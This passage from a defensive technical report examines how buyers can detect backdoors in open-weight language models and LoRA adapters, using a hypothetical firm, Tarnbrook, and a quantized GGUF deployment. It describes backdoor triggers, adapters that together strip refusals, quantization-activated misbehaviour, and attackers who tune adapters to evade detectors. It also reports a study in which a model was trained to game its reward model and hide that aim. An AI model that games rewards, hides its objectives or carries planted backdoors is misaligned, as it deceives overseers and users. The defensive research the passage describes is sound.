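A probe can recognise a backdoor when it activates, but only if the prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to rely on a probe to check an unknown model before use. A probe may be more useful for monitoring the live system, where an attacker would eventually have to send the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the result may not carry over to another model family, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

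Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view by breaking activations down into a larger set of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a subject. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so a reviewer who disables a suspicious feature still needs to check that the behaviour has stopped.

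*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that, in the backdoored models it examined, harmful requests with a trigger produced activations much like those of harmless requests. A monitor that looks for signs of harmful requests in activations would probably miss them, which could mislead a reviewer who relies on it.

### Comparing a model with its claimed base

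If the publisher names the base model, the reviewer can download the exact revision and subtract its weights from the published model's to see which parts changed and by how much. This can also expose a false description, such as a model card that lists only a small fine-tune of the attention layers when the lookup tables have changed too.

The comparison has to cover every tensor. In BadEngram, a reviewer who checked only the main network or only the lookup table would have found no difference, because the altered weights lay between the two. Fogel and colleagues built a checker that compares the files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the altered version. But it would also have accepted a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed the list.

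If a model is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference from the original is a finding, even if the reviewer doesn't know what it does. A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its base, so subtracting the base's weights shows where the two differ, but not whether the difference includes a backdoor. Running the same prompts through both models narrows the question, but the reviewer can test only a sample of possible prompts and may miss the ones that trigger a backdoor. Some detectors examine a separate adapter on its own.

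Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend establishing where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes their joint guidance: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, the companies advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

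### Open-ended auditing

All of these methods look for a particular kind of evidence. An auditor can also ask more generally what is wrong with a model and use whatever methods seem promising. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this approach in a blind exercise in 2025.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim. During training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. The researchers invented 52 flaws in such scoring, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They taught Claude about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which indicated that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

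Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After an initial period, the organisers told them about one of the odd behaviours and asked them to find its cause and other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams found the answer, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not.

The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the scoring flaws. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about AI systems with concerning behaviours and looking through the features that became active. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence worked just as well. But when researchers started from a strange recipe, a search found only more recipes, while the active features led them to the scoring flaws. By turning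 those features on and off, the researchers could also confirm that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

Other tactics required no special tools. When an auditor wrote the beginning of a supposedly private note, the model sometimes continued it and revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. It also revealed more when it had to write the user's side of the conversation.

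Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's problem may not be traceable to a small set of training documents. The task was also easier than finding a typical backdoor, because the teams knew something was wrong and the model's odd behavior in everyday conversations gave them clues. A backdoor with a rare trigger provides no such clues. Tarnbrook's reviewer, who has the weights but probably no training data, is in much the same position as the team that failed.

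Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can now repeat the exercise. A buyer could use the model to test a reviewer's methods before trusting them on a model with unknown faults.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

The methods above might improve, but there is a mathematical limit to what any of them can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about classifiers, which assign an input to a category. Both results assume that the detector has a realistic amount of computing power.

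The first result covers a detector that can send inputs to a model but cannot see its weights. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. An attacker can take any classifier and build a second one that gives a different answer only when the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. The attacker can then activate the backdoor at will. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ, so no practical number of test queries will expose the backdoor.

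In the second result, the detector has access to everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers particular kinds of simple network in which the first layer is random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. A malicious trainer replaces the random numbers with others that have a secret pattern. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, one of them related to problems used in modern encryption, are too hard to solve in practice. If they are, nobody can efficiently distinguish the altered network from an honest one.

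Together, the results rule out a universal backdoor detector if the assumptions hold. A company that says its scanner can certify any model as clean is overstating what the scanner can do.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can construct some undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Its first construction adds machinery for checking signatures, which a reviewer with access to the weights might notice. Its second has not been proven undetectable in large language models, whose developers train all the layers. An attacker who fine-tunes a language model in the usual way has no guarantee that the backdoor will be undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors that its developers had planted by fine-tuning. A reviewer who has the clean original can also detect any change by comparing the files. A defence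 may also work without detecting the backdoor, for example by slightly altering each input so that an exact trigger no longer matches.

### Testing the compressed version

Tarnbrook's server runs a quantized GGUF file, so a reviewer who tests the full-precision model has tested different weights. Quantization rounds the weights, which usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but someone who controls the original weights can choose them so that the model behaves well before rounding and badly afterwards.

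*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this for GGUF itself, using three language models and nine types of GGUF compression. The models appeared normal at full precision but misbehaved after compression. In the experiment on code generation, the share of insecure answers differed by up to 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and compressed versions.

In this attack the converter works correctly. If Tarnbrook's reviewer repeated the conversion in-house to check the hosted service, the two files would match and both would contain the bad behaviour. The match would show that the service hadn't tampered with the file, but not that the model was safe.

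Compression can also cause harm without an attacker. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in guidance reported by Help Net Security, that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its built-in protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks. A customer who checks only whether the compressed assistant still answers questions correctly might not notice that it has become easier to talk into giving an improper refund.

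The reviewer should therefore run the safety and behaviour tests on the exact GGUF file, then run the same prompts on the full-precision version with random sampling turned off. Small differences in wording are normal. A refusal that disappears, a new tool call or a new security flaw in generated code needs an explanation. If a scanner cannot read GGUF, the reviewer can expand the rounded weights into a format it can read. The expanded copy keeps the rounded values, so it is much closer to the deployed model than the full-precision version is.

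*You Are the Trigger* cites research in which fine-tuning itself activated a model's backdoor. If Tarnbrook later fine-tunes a model, it will have to repeat the behaviour tests on the new version, even if it trains only on its own support conversations.

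## What can be learned by inspecting a fine-tuning adapter?

An adapter file contains little besides what its author changed, so a reviewer can study the change without separating it from billions of unchanged weights. In published tests, purpose-built detectors have separated backdoored adapters from clean ones without error. However, the adapters in those tests came from a few training recipes. When researchers changed the attack type, base model or adapter rank, some of the same detectors did little better than guessing.

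### Why adapters need their own review

A company may choose a base model from a well-known developer, check its hash, and then load an adapter from an unknown source. An adapter of a few dozen megabytes can change every answer the model gives, yet the base model's hash will still match. Many server programs can also load, swap and combine adapters while they run, so customers may later use adapters that a reviewer never saw.

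An attacker needs very little data to plant a backdoor in an adapter. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect prompt injection. An adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples and 546 ordinary ones classified all 60 test attacks as harmless when a particular phrase preceded them. Its accuracy on the ordinary test was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained on clean data.

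### Details to settle first

Before measuring anything, the reviewer needs to know what the adapter changes and how the software applies the change. The first step is to identify the exact revision of the base model. An adapter made for one revision will usually load onto another, or onto someone else's fine-tuned version, because the matrices have the same shape. Loading without an error therefore doesn't show that the customer has the right base.

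The reviewer then lists every tensor in the file. Some adapters change only the attention matrices, which relate each token to the ones before it. Others also change the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. A file may also contain complete replacements for some layers, which an analysis of only the A and B matrices would miss.

The configuration file contains the rank r and the scaling settings. The scaling factor is usually α/r, but some adapters use α/√r instead. If α and r are both 16, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 4, so a reviewer who assumes the wrong one will misjudge the size of the adapter's change to the model's weights by a factor of four.

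If the adapter comes with its own tokenizer files, the reviewer compares them with the base model's and looks for added tokens. Finally, the reviewer asks whether anyone merged several adapters into this one before publishing it, and in what proportions, though the author may be the only person who can answer.

### Measuring the change

For each matrix that the adapter alters, the reviewer computes the singular values of the change, ΔW = (α/r)BA. Any matrix can be split into independent directions that each turn one input pattern into one output pattern, and the singular values are the strengths of those directions. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix, even if the matrix has 16.8 million entries. The reviewer can find them without building the large matrix, because a standard calculation on A and B yields a 16 by 16 matrix with the same nonzero singular values.

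Suppose two rank-4 adapters each change one matrix. The first change has singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the second has 5, 5, 5 and 5. The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the change's overall size (the Frobenius norm), so each square shows how much its direction contributes.

| | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 103 | 100 |
| Overall size | 10.1 | 10.0 |
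| Share of the strongest direction | 100/103 = 97% | 25/100 = 25% |

The two changes are almost the same size, but one is concentrated in a single direction and the other is spread evenly.

Neither one strong direction nor an even spread proves intent. A backdoor that links one trigger to one reply is simple to learn and may need only one strong direction, but so may a harmless adapter that makes a model answer in a fixed format. An even spread could come from training on many tasks, with or without a backdoor. Size doesn't prove intent either, because it grows with α, which developers adjust for ordinary reasons. These measurements are useful only when compared with those from known clean adapters for the same base model, with the same rank and a similar task.

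The directions can be more informative than their strengths. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the strongest directions in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base correspond to newly learned behaviours. In commercial models, they could tell that developers had focused on mathematics, emoji or writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) uses a similar idea to detect image adapters trained on child sexual abuse material. The leading direction reveals the training subject, so a moderator can screen the file without generating any images.

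### A perfect score on three model families

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (February 2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues tested a detector on adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to build the detector, then 50 of each to test it. Half the poisoned adapters responded to a rare token, "cf", and half to the phrase "Important update:". Between 1% and 5% of the examples used to train the poisoned adapters were poisoned.

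The detector computes five numbers for each of four attention matrices, 20 in all:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value as a share of their sum (77% and 25% in the toy case, where the values are not squared)
- the entropy, which measures how evenly the strength is spread
- the kurtosis, which is high if a few entries of the matrix are extreme

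A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines the 20 numbers into one score. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

The test adapters were new, but they were made much like the ones used to build the detector, with the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates. The clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. Each adapter changed only one layer, the 21st, whereas many published adapters change all of them. The study also lists the datasets used for its clean adapters but not those used for its poisoned ones. If the two groups also differed in subject, the detector may have picked up some of that difference. With 50 clean test adapters per model, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

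Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tried to read the backdoor's planted response from the weights. They mapped the strongest direction of one matrix to vocabulary tokens and looked for the planted word among the top 20. At 5% poisoning, the word ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% it was usually missing. A strange word near the top would therefore give a reviewer a lead, but an ordinary list is only weak evidence that the adapter is clean.

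The researchers acknowledge that their detector needs a new set of labelled adapters for every model family. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and describe robustness against one who does as an open problem.

### A perfect score that disappeared at 7 billion parameters

Lelle's May 2026 study used 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each poisoned adapter was trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples, and the backdoors worked anywhere from about a third of the time to nearly always. Lelle tried two kinds of detector.

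The behavioural detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of known attacks and counts how often the adapter labels the attack harmless. It calculates the average rate across all phrases and the gap between that average and the highest rate for any phrase. The backdoor's trigger was a citation of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Even when the list didn't include that exact phrase, the detector classified all 34 adapters correctly, because the backdoor also responded to other RFC citations. With no RFC citations in the list, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the measure.

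The weight-based detector measures the size of the change in each of 196 matrices and scores the adapter by how much those sizes vary. Every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, but the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean score. Lelle had compared 19 such statistics on the same 34 adapters and set the threshold at the highest clean score, which guaranteed no false alarms on those adapters. A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four and raising a false alarm.

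Another result in the same study suggests that the statistic may not measure the backdoor at all. Three further adapters, whose training data included only 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples, had no working backdoor. All three scored above the clean adapters, and two scored higher than typical adapters with working backdoors. Some other effect of the altered training data may have raised the scores.

Lelle then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The AUROC, the chance that a poisoned adapter scores higher than a clean one, fell from 1.00 to 0.65, and none of the other statistics exceeded 0.70. Random differences between training runs had a larger effect than the poisoning. Backdoors in the 7B model also needed fewer poisoned examples. Tarnbrook's model has about 8 billion parameters, so the 7B results are the closer guide.

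The behavioural detector transferred better. With its original threshold, it correctly classified seven adapters for the 7B model and four for Llama-3.2-1B. But it depends on whether the list of test phrases happens to include one similar to the trigger. When Lelle used a different trigger, resembling an administrator's override, and removed every similar phrase from the list, the gap measure no longer distinguished poisoned adapters from a clean one. The reviewer also has to know what a harmful answer would look like, which is easy for a classifier with two possible answers but harder for a support assistant that writes free text.

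### Unfamiliar recipes and informed attackers

The two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about which statistics reveal a poisoned adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was a weak clue and concentration a stronger one. In Lelle's tests, size worked best and concentration was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.64. The adapters differed in so many ways that it is hard to say why, but one likely reason is that Lelle's also changed the feed-forward matrices, where the poisoning left its largest mark. When Lelle replaced the output of one type of feed-forward matrix in four layers with that of a clean adapter, the backdoor's success rate dropped from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in one type of attention matrix never brought the rate below 47%. A reviewer who relied on either study's preferred statistic alone could miss poisoning that the other study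 detected.

Earlier work shows more clearly how detectors perform on unfamiliar adapters. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduces PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters, and a neural network that classifies adapters directly from their attention weights. The network was 98% to 100% accurate on the kinds of attack it was trained on, which included rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. The table shows how this network and Lelle's weight statistic performed when conditions changed.

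| Study | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The kind of trigger | 98–100% accuracy | 50–64% in 11 of 12 tests, 95% in the other |
| Sun and colleagues | LoRA to AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training | 100% accuracy | 50% |
| Lelle | Qwen2.5-1.5B to 7B | AUROC 1.00 | AUROC 0.65 |
| Lelle | Rank 16 to rank 8, same threshold | Caught 30 of 30 poisoned | Caught 0 of 3 |
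| Lelle | Rank 16 to rank 32, same threshold | Flagged 0 of 4 clean | Flagged 3 of 3 clean |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. Some of these failures have a remedy. Sun and colleagues trained on three kinds of attack at once, combined the resulting networks, and reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the fourth kind. Lelle's statistic worked again at ranks 8 and 32 with new thresholds, though only six adapters were available at each rank. For both remedies, the reviewer needs suitable reference adapters, and PEFTGuard also needs a new classifier for any base model with different matrix sizes.

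Poisoned adapters are harder to detect when the attacker knows how the detector works. Sun and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the same training data and settings used for PEFTGuard. The attacker could then build a copy of it and adjust poisoned adapters until the copy classified them as clean. In one test, all the adjusted adapters evaded PEFTGuard and were still 97% accurate on ordinary inputs. The backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 46%, which may still be enough for an attacker who can try twice. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that evasion considerably reduces an adapter's performance.

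Neither 2026 study includes such a test. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares several ways of finding what a fine-tune changed, and includes backdoors designed to evade particular methods. Until researchers routinely test adapter detectors against backdoors designed to evade them, a low score is weak evidence that an adapter is clean, though a high score is a good reason to investigate it.

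A reviewer who finds a suspicious direction may want to delete it and keep the rest of the adapter. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that this kind of repair took under five seconds and stopped the backdoor completely, but a single round of reactivation training restored the backdoor. Discarding the adapter is safer if the customer can manage without it.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

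If a server applies two adapters at once, the base weights W become W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂. The adapters' effects on the model's behaviour don't simply add, because each layer processes the previous layer's output and small changes can cancel or reinforce each other. A combination of two adapters can therefore fail a review that each adapter passed separately.

In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) built sets of language-model adapters that behave normally on their own but make the model stop refusing harmful requests when the right set is loaded together. The attack needs no trigger in the prompt, and testing each adapter alone would not reveal it. *LoRango* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack on image generators, in which each adapter contains changes that roughly cancel out until its partner is present. The attack succeeded about 98% of the time with the matching pair loaded and less than 5% with one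 adapter alone.

An attacker may not need to control both adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called LoRATK, in which the attacker trains a backdoor that changes only feed-forward matrices, then merges it with someone else's adapter for the attention matrices. The merge needs no further training and leaves the attention matrices unchanged, so the detector from the February study would compute the same 20 numbers for the merged adapter as for the harmless original. A reviewer therefore has to examine every matrix that the adapter changes, including those the detector ignores.

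Nobody can test every combination of adapters. A library of 20 has 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible sets of two or more, even with fixed mixing proportions. The practical answer is to have the customer list the combinations it uses, test those, and configure the server to refuse the rest.

Keeping an adapter separate can also make it easier to monitor while the model runs. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the adapter's activations and rejects inputs that cause unusual spikes. Merging the adapter into the base model can dilute that signal.

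### Why approval applies to one base model

The customer runs the base weights plus the adapter's update (W + ΔW), so a reviewer who approves an adapter has approved it only for use with a particular base. The same file produces a different model when added to a different base. Even a compressed copy of the same base can differ enough to matter. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) presents an adapter that passes a review at full precision and causes malicious behavior only after someone quantizes the base.

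How to interpret a test result also depends on the base model. If an adapted model fulfils 95% of harmful requests, the adapter may have removed its refusals, or the base model may never have refused them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports an attack whose 95% to 96% success rate mostly reflected a weak base model. The reviewer can distinguish these cases only by sending the same requests to the base model alone.

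Identical training data can leave different backdoors in different models. In Lelle's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to respond to "RFC", while Llama-3.2-1B learned to respond to "per", the first word of the same trigger. The Llama backdoor also worked with a nonsense phrase that began with "perfunctory". Test phrases that expose a backdoor in one model may therefore miss its counterpart in another.

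### What the review should record at Tarnbrook

The best evidence would be the engineer's original download of the adapter. If only the full-precision merged model survives, the reviewer can subtract the base model's weights from it. A rank-16 adapter should leave at most 16 sizeable singular values per matrix, apart from rounding error. More than 16 would mean someone also changed the weights in another way. If only the GGUF file survives, its rounding may hide the adapter's smaller singular values.

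The reviewer needs clean adapters to compare with the stranger's. They could train 20 rank-16 adapters on ordinary customer-support conversations, using Tarnbrook's base model and a different random seed each time. ProjectDiscovery spent about $8 on its adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, so 20 might cost around $160. A harmless adapter trained with the same recipe would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring above all 20. However, the stranger's recipe is unknown, so an unusual score could reflect a different learning rate.

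| Item | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|
| Adapter files | Source account, revision, and a hash of each file |
| Base model | Exact revision used, and whether the adapter's configuration names the same one |
| Structure | Every altered matrix, the rank, α and the scaling rule, any added tokens or replaced layers |
| Merge | Whether adding (α/r)BA to the base reproduces the engineer's merged model |
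| Weight statistics | Size and concentration for each matrix, the reference adapters, and the thresholds, fixed in advance |
| Behaviour | Answers to the same refund and order requests from the base alone, the base with the adapter, and the deployed GGUF file |
| Combinations | None in use, so the approval covers this adapter alone |
| Untested | Triggers outside the test prompts, attackers who know the detector, and the author's training data |

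The written conclusion should be equally specific. The reviewer could report finding no sign of the tested kinds of backdoor in this adapter, on this revision of the base model, in this GGUF file.

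## What does a digital signature on a model prove?

A valid digital signature on a model shows that whoever controls a particular key or account signed exactly these files. A user who already knows which key or account the publisher uses can therefore check whether the files are the ones the publisher released. The signature doesn't show that the files are safe to load or free of backdoors, because a publisher can also sign a harmful model.

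### From a hash to a signature

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The hash of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and changing a single bit to make the word "Hello" produces a hash that begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a reviewer can treat files with matching hashes as identical.

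A hash alone doesn't identify the publisher. An attacker who controls a model's web page can replace both the model and the hash printed beside it, and the two will still match. A digital signature adds a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. For a message m and a signature σ:

σ = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, σ) = true or false

Verification returns "true" only if someone with the matching private key signed exactly this message. An attacker without that key has no practical way to compute a valid signature.

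### The OpenSSF format, step by step

In the OpenSSF Model Signing format, the signed message is a short list of hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the list's contents, and the procedure has five steps.

1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer.
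2. It writes the file names and hashes into one list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate signature file.
4. The user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, and checks that the signer is the one the user expects.
5. It hashes the files on the user's disk and compares each hash with the manifest. A single mismatch makes verification fail.

The signature is in its own file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model, and the method works the same way for safetensors, GGUF or any other format. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives the reasons for hashing files individually. A tool can hash many files in parallel and split very large ones into portions. If a repository offers the same model as safetensors and pickle, a user can verify just the copy they need. The single signature over the whole list of hashes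 also prevents an attacker from pairing genuine weights with a genuine but outdated tokenizer.

A reviewer should check how the customer's tool treats files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. If the tool ignores them, someone could add a chat template or a Python file and the signature would still verify. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject uploads with unlisted files.

A signature check can't detect changes made to the model after the check. OpenSSF recommends signing during training and verifying when someone uploads the model, deploys it or uses it to build another model. CoSAI would verify just before the server reads the model from disk, to catch changes made in storage after download.

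### One changed byte, and a backdoor that passes

Suppose the creator of Tarnbrook's adapter had signed its three files: the weights, the configuration and the README. The configuration sets both α and the rank r to 16, so the scaling factor α/r is 1. An intruder in Tarnbrook's storage edits one character, changing α from 16 to 96. This makes the adapter's effect on every matrix six times as strong without changing the weights. The configuration's hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest, so verification fails. If Tarnbrook had verified only the weight file, it would have missed the change.

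The intruder can try to cover up the change, as the third and fourth rows show.

| What happened | Hashes match the manifest | Signature fits the manifest | Expected signer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| The intruder changes one byte | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| The intruder also corrects the hash in the manifest | Yes | No | – | Fails |
| The intruder signs the new manifest with another key | Yes | Yes | No | Fails, if the user specified the right signer |
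| The author trained a backdoor into the adapter before signing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |

In the last row, the signature works as intended. It shows that Tarnbrook received the adapter its author released, but that adapter contained a backdoor. The poisoned adapters that Lelle and ProjectDiscovery trained would also pass signature verification if their makers had signed them.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

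The simplest way for a publisher to tie a signature to its name is to create one key pair and use it for every release. The user then has to obtain the public key by a route that an attacker doesn't control. The publisher has to protect the private key for years, perhaps in a dedicated device or a managed service. CoSAI warns that such keys can leak, which would let a thief sign malicious models in the publisher's name.

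A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation. A user who trusts the authority that issues the certificates can accept keys from many publishers without collecting each key separately. Companies can also run their own certificate authority, which works well for models that never leave the company. The OpenSSF tool also accepts self-signed certificates, but an outsider must then rely on the publisher's claim about who holds the key.

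Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the developer or automated training job proves its identity through a login provider. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the publisher stores proof of the log entry with the model. Users can still verify the signature years after the certificate expires.

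This method leaves no permanent key for a thief to copy, but someone who takes over the publisher's login account can sign as the publisher for as long as they control it. A rogue insider with access to the signing identity can also produce a valid signature. The log only makes that signature visible, and someone at the company has to watch for entries that nobody authorised. Sigstore therefore goes too far in arguing that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models under the company's name.

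To verify a Sigstore signature, the user enters the identity and login provider they expect. The tool can check whether these match the certificate, but it can't check whether the user is expecting the right ones. If Tarnbrook's adapter had a Sigstore signature, it might show that a certain email account had signed the adapter. Nobody at Tarnbrook knows who owns the account, so the signature would be of modest use, but the company could at least tell whether the next version came from the same account.

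### Why a converted model needs its own signature

Merging and quantizing changed the weights of Tarnbrook's model, so a signature from the base model's developer or the adapter's author would not verify against the GGUF file on Tarnbrook's server.

CoSAI therefore wants everyone who alters a model to sign the result, whether they retrained, fine-tuned, distilled or quantized it. A new signature alone would identify only the last person in the chain, so the signed statement should also name the input files. At Tarnbrook, a complete chain would have four links.

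| Artifact | Signer | What the statement should name |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its developer | The files released |
| Adapter | The unknown author | The hash of the base model used in training |
| Merged model | Tarnbrook's engineer | The hashes of the base and the adapter |
| GGUF file | The conversion service | The hash of the merged model, the converter's version and the compression settings |

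CoSAI's paper calls this signature chaining and places it at the second of three maturity levels. At the first level, publishers sign individual models. At the third, they add structured statements that a customer's software can check against company policy. CoSAI expects that organisations at different levels will have to work together for some time, and that customers will often have to accept a partial chain. If the adapter's author signed nothing, Tarnbrook could still sign the merge and require a signed conversion, but the chain would not show who made the downloaded adapter.

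The conversion service's statement about its source is also only a claim, but a reviewer who has the merged model can test it by repeating the conversion.

A genuine, signed conversion may still be defective. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a paper about faulty compressed models in public registries, cites earlier studies with mixed results. In one study of reported converter failures, a third of the failures produced models that computed the wrong thing. In another, converted models kept their accuracy. The signature would verify in both situations, so a customer still has to test the converted file.

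### Who signs models today

Sigstore worked with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer for about a year before releasing version 1.0 of the signing tool. OpenSSF published the format as a specification on 25 June 2025, and CoSAI recommended it that September.

NVIDIA is the best-documented adopter. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer signed models. NVIDIA signs each version just before publication and marks it with a badge. The announcement doesn't report how many customers verify the signatures. The badge doesn't protect a server that downloads a model automatically without verifying its signature.

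NVIDIA's example of a signed model is Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that they have the files NVIDIA published, but not that NVIDIA started from exactly what Meta released. A customer who wants to confirm that needs a signature or a hash from Meta.

NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to get the certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the model and the signature. An intruder who controlled the whole service could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. Customers can reduce this risk by getting the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through another channel, and keeping their own copy.

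Sigstore's launch post says the tool makes integration with other hubs possible. A site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle could verify each signature at upload and show the result on the model's page. It could also sign any model that arrives without a signature, but this would prove much less, only that the file hadn't changed since the upload. If a thief used a stolen password to upload a poisoned model, the hub would sign that too.

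### A valid file from the wrong publisher

Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a malicious imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, shows why a user has to know who should have signed a model. Its files would have matched the hashes on its own page. If the impostor had signed them, verification would also have succeeded for a user who copied the expected signer's identity from the fake model card.

CoSAI argues that if a publisher signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that publisher's work. This is true for users who know that the publisher signs everything, know which identity it signs with, and reject any model that fails the check. Signing would not have helped someone who found Open-OSS/privacy-filter in a list of trending models and followed the instructions that came with it.

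The repository's apparent popularity also gave users false reassurance. Its download counter reached about 244,000, but that was probably inflated, so it's a poor estimate of how many people were at risk. *Broken on Arrival* makes the more general point that download counts don't establish whether a model is reliable.

Abandoned account names could cause a similar problem. If a developer deletes its account on a hub and the hub lets someone else register the name, every script and tutorial that uses the old name would point to the new owner's files, without any break-in. A script that requests the latest version would download whatever is there, but one that requests an exact revision should fail because the new repository doesn't contain it. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), which examines how institutions admit outside software and models, likewise finds that a public hub identity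 may not be enough without a pinned revision and controls on individual files.

A signature helps here if the new owner doesn't have the old owner's private key. The protection is weaker if the signing identity is an email address whose domain has expired, because someone who buys the domain may be able to recreate the address, log in and sign under the original identity. A reviewer should therefore treat a new release after a long silence with some suspicion.

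Some organisations leave this work to a cloud provider by importing models from its catalogue. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, Hugging Face's integration with Microsoft's Azure cloud requires safetensors files, restricts custom code and scans models before a customer can import them. The customer relies on the operator for checks that few companies could do well on their own. An obscure adapter like Tarnbrook's is unlikely to be in such a catalogue.

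### Provenance before behaviour

On 16 October, Scovetta (2026) announced a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security reports that the paper's advice to put provenance before behaviour relies on signatures to confirm that the file received is the one originally published.

One experiment supports the companies' view that behavioural tests cannot establish what an artifact is. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) describes two adapters for the model Qwen3-14B, each trained on a different version of a policy. The two versions required incompatible answers in 32 cases, so the adapters' training data conflicted. But when the researchers removed the information about which policy was in force from the test prompts, the adapters produced identical plans in all 80 test cases. Nobody could have told from those answers which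 adapter had learned the outdated policy. The paper notes that the experiment shows this can happen but does not measure how often it does.

Behavioural tests can still show that a model is mislabelled. If a reviewer runs the developer's own release and a supposed copy on the same software with random sampling turned off, and their answers clearly differ, the copy is probably not what its label claims. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the copy is genuine, since a backdoored copy would also match on every prompt without the trigger.

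Comparing hashes before testing can also save time. The comparison takes minutes, but if Tarnbrook spends two weeks testing a model and then discovers that its server has a different one, it has to start again.

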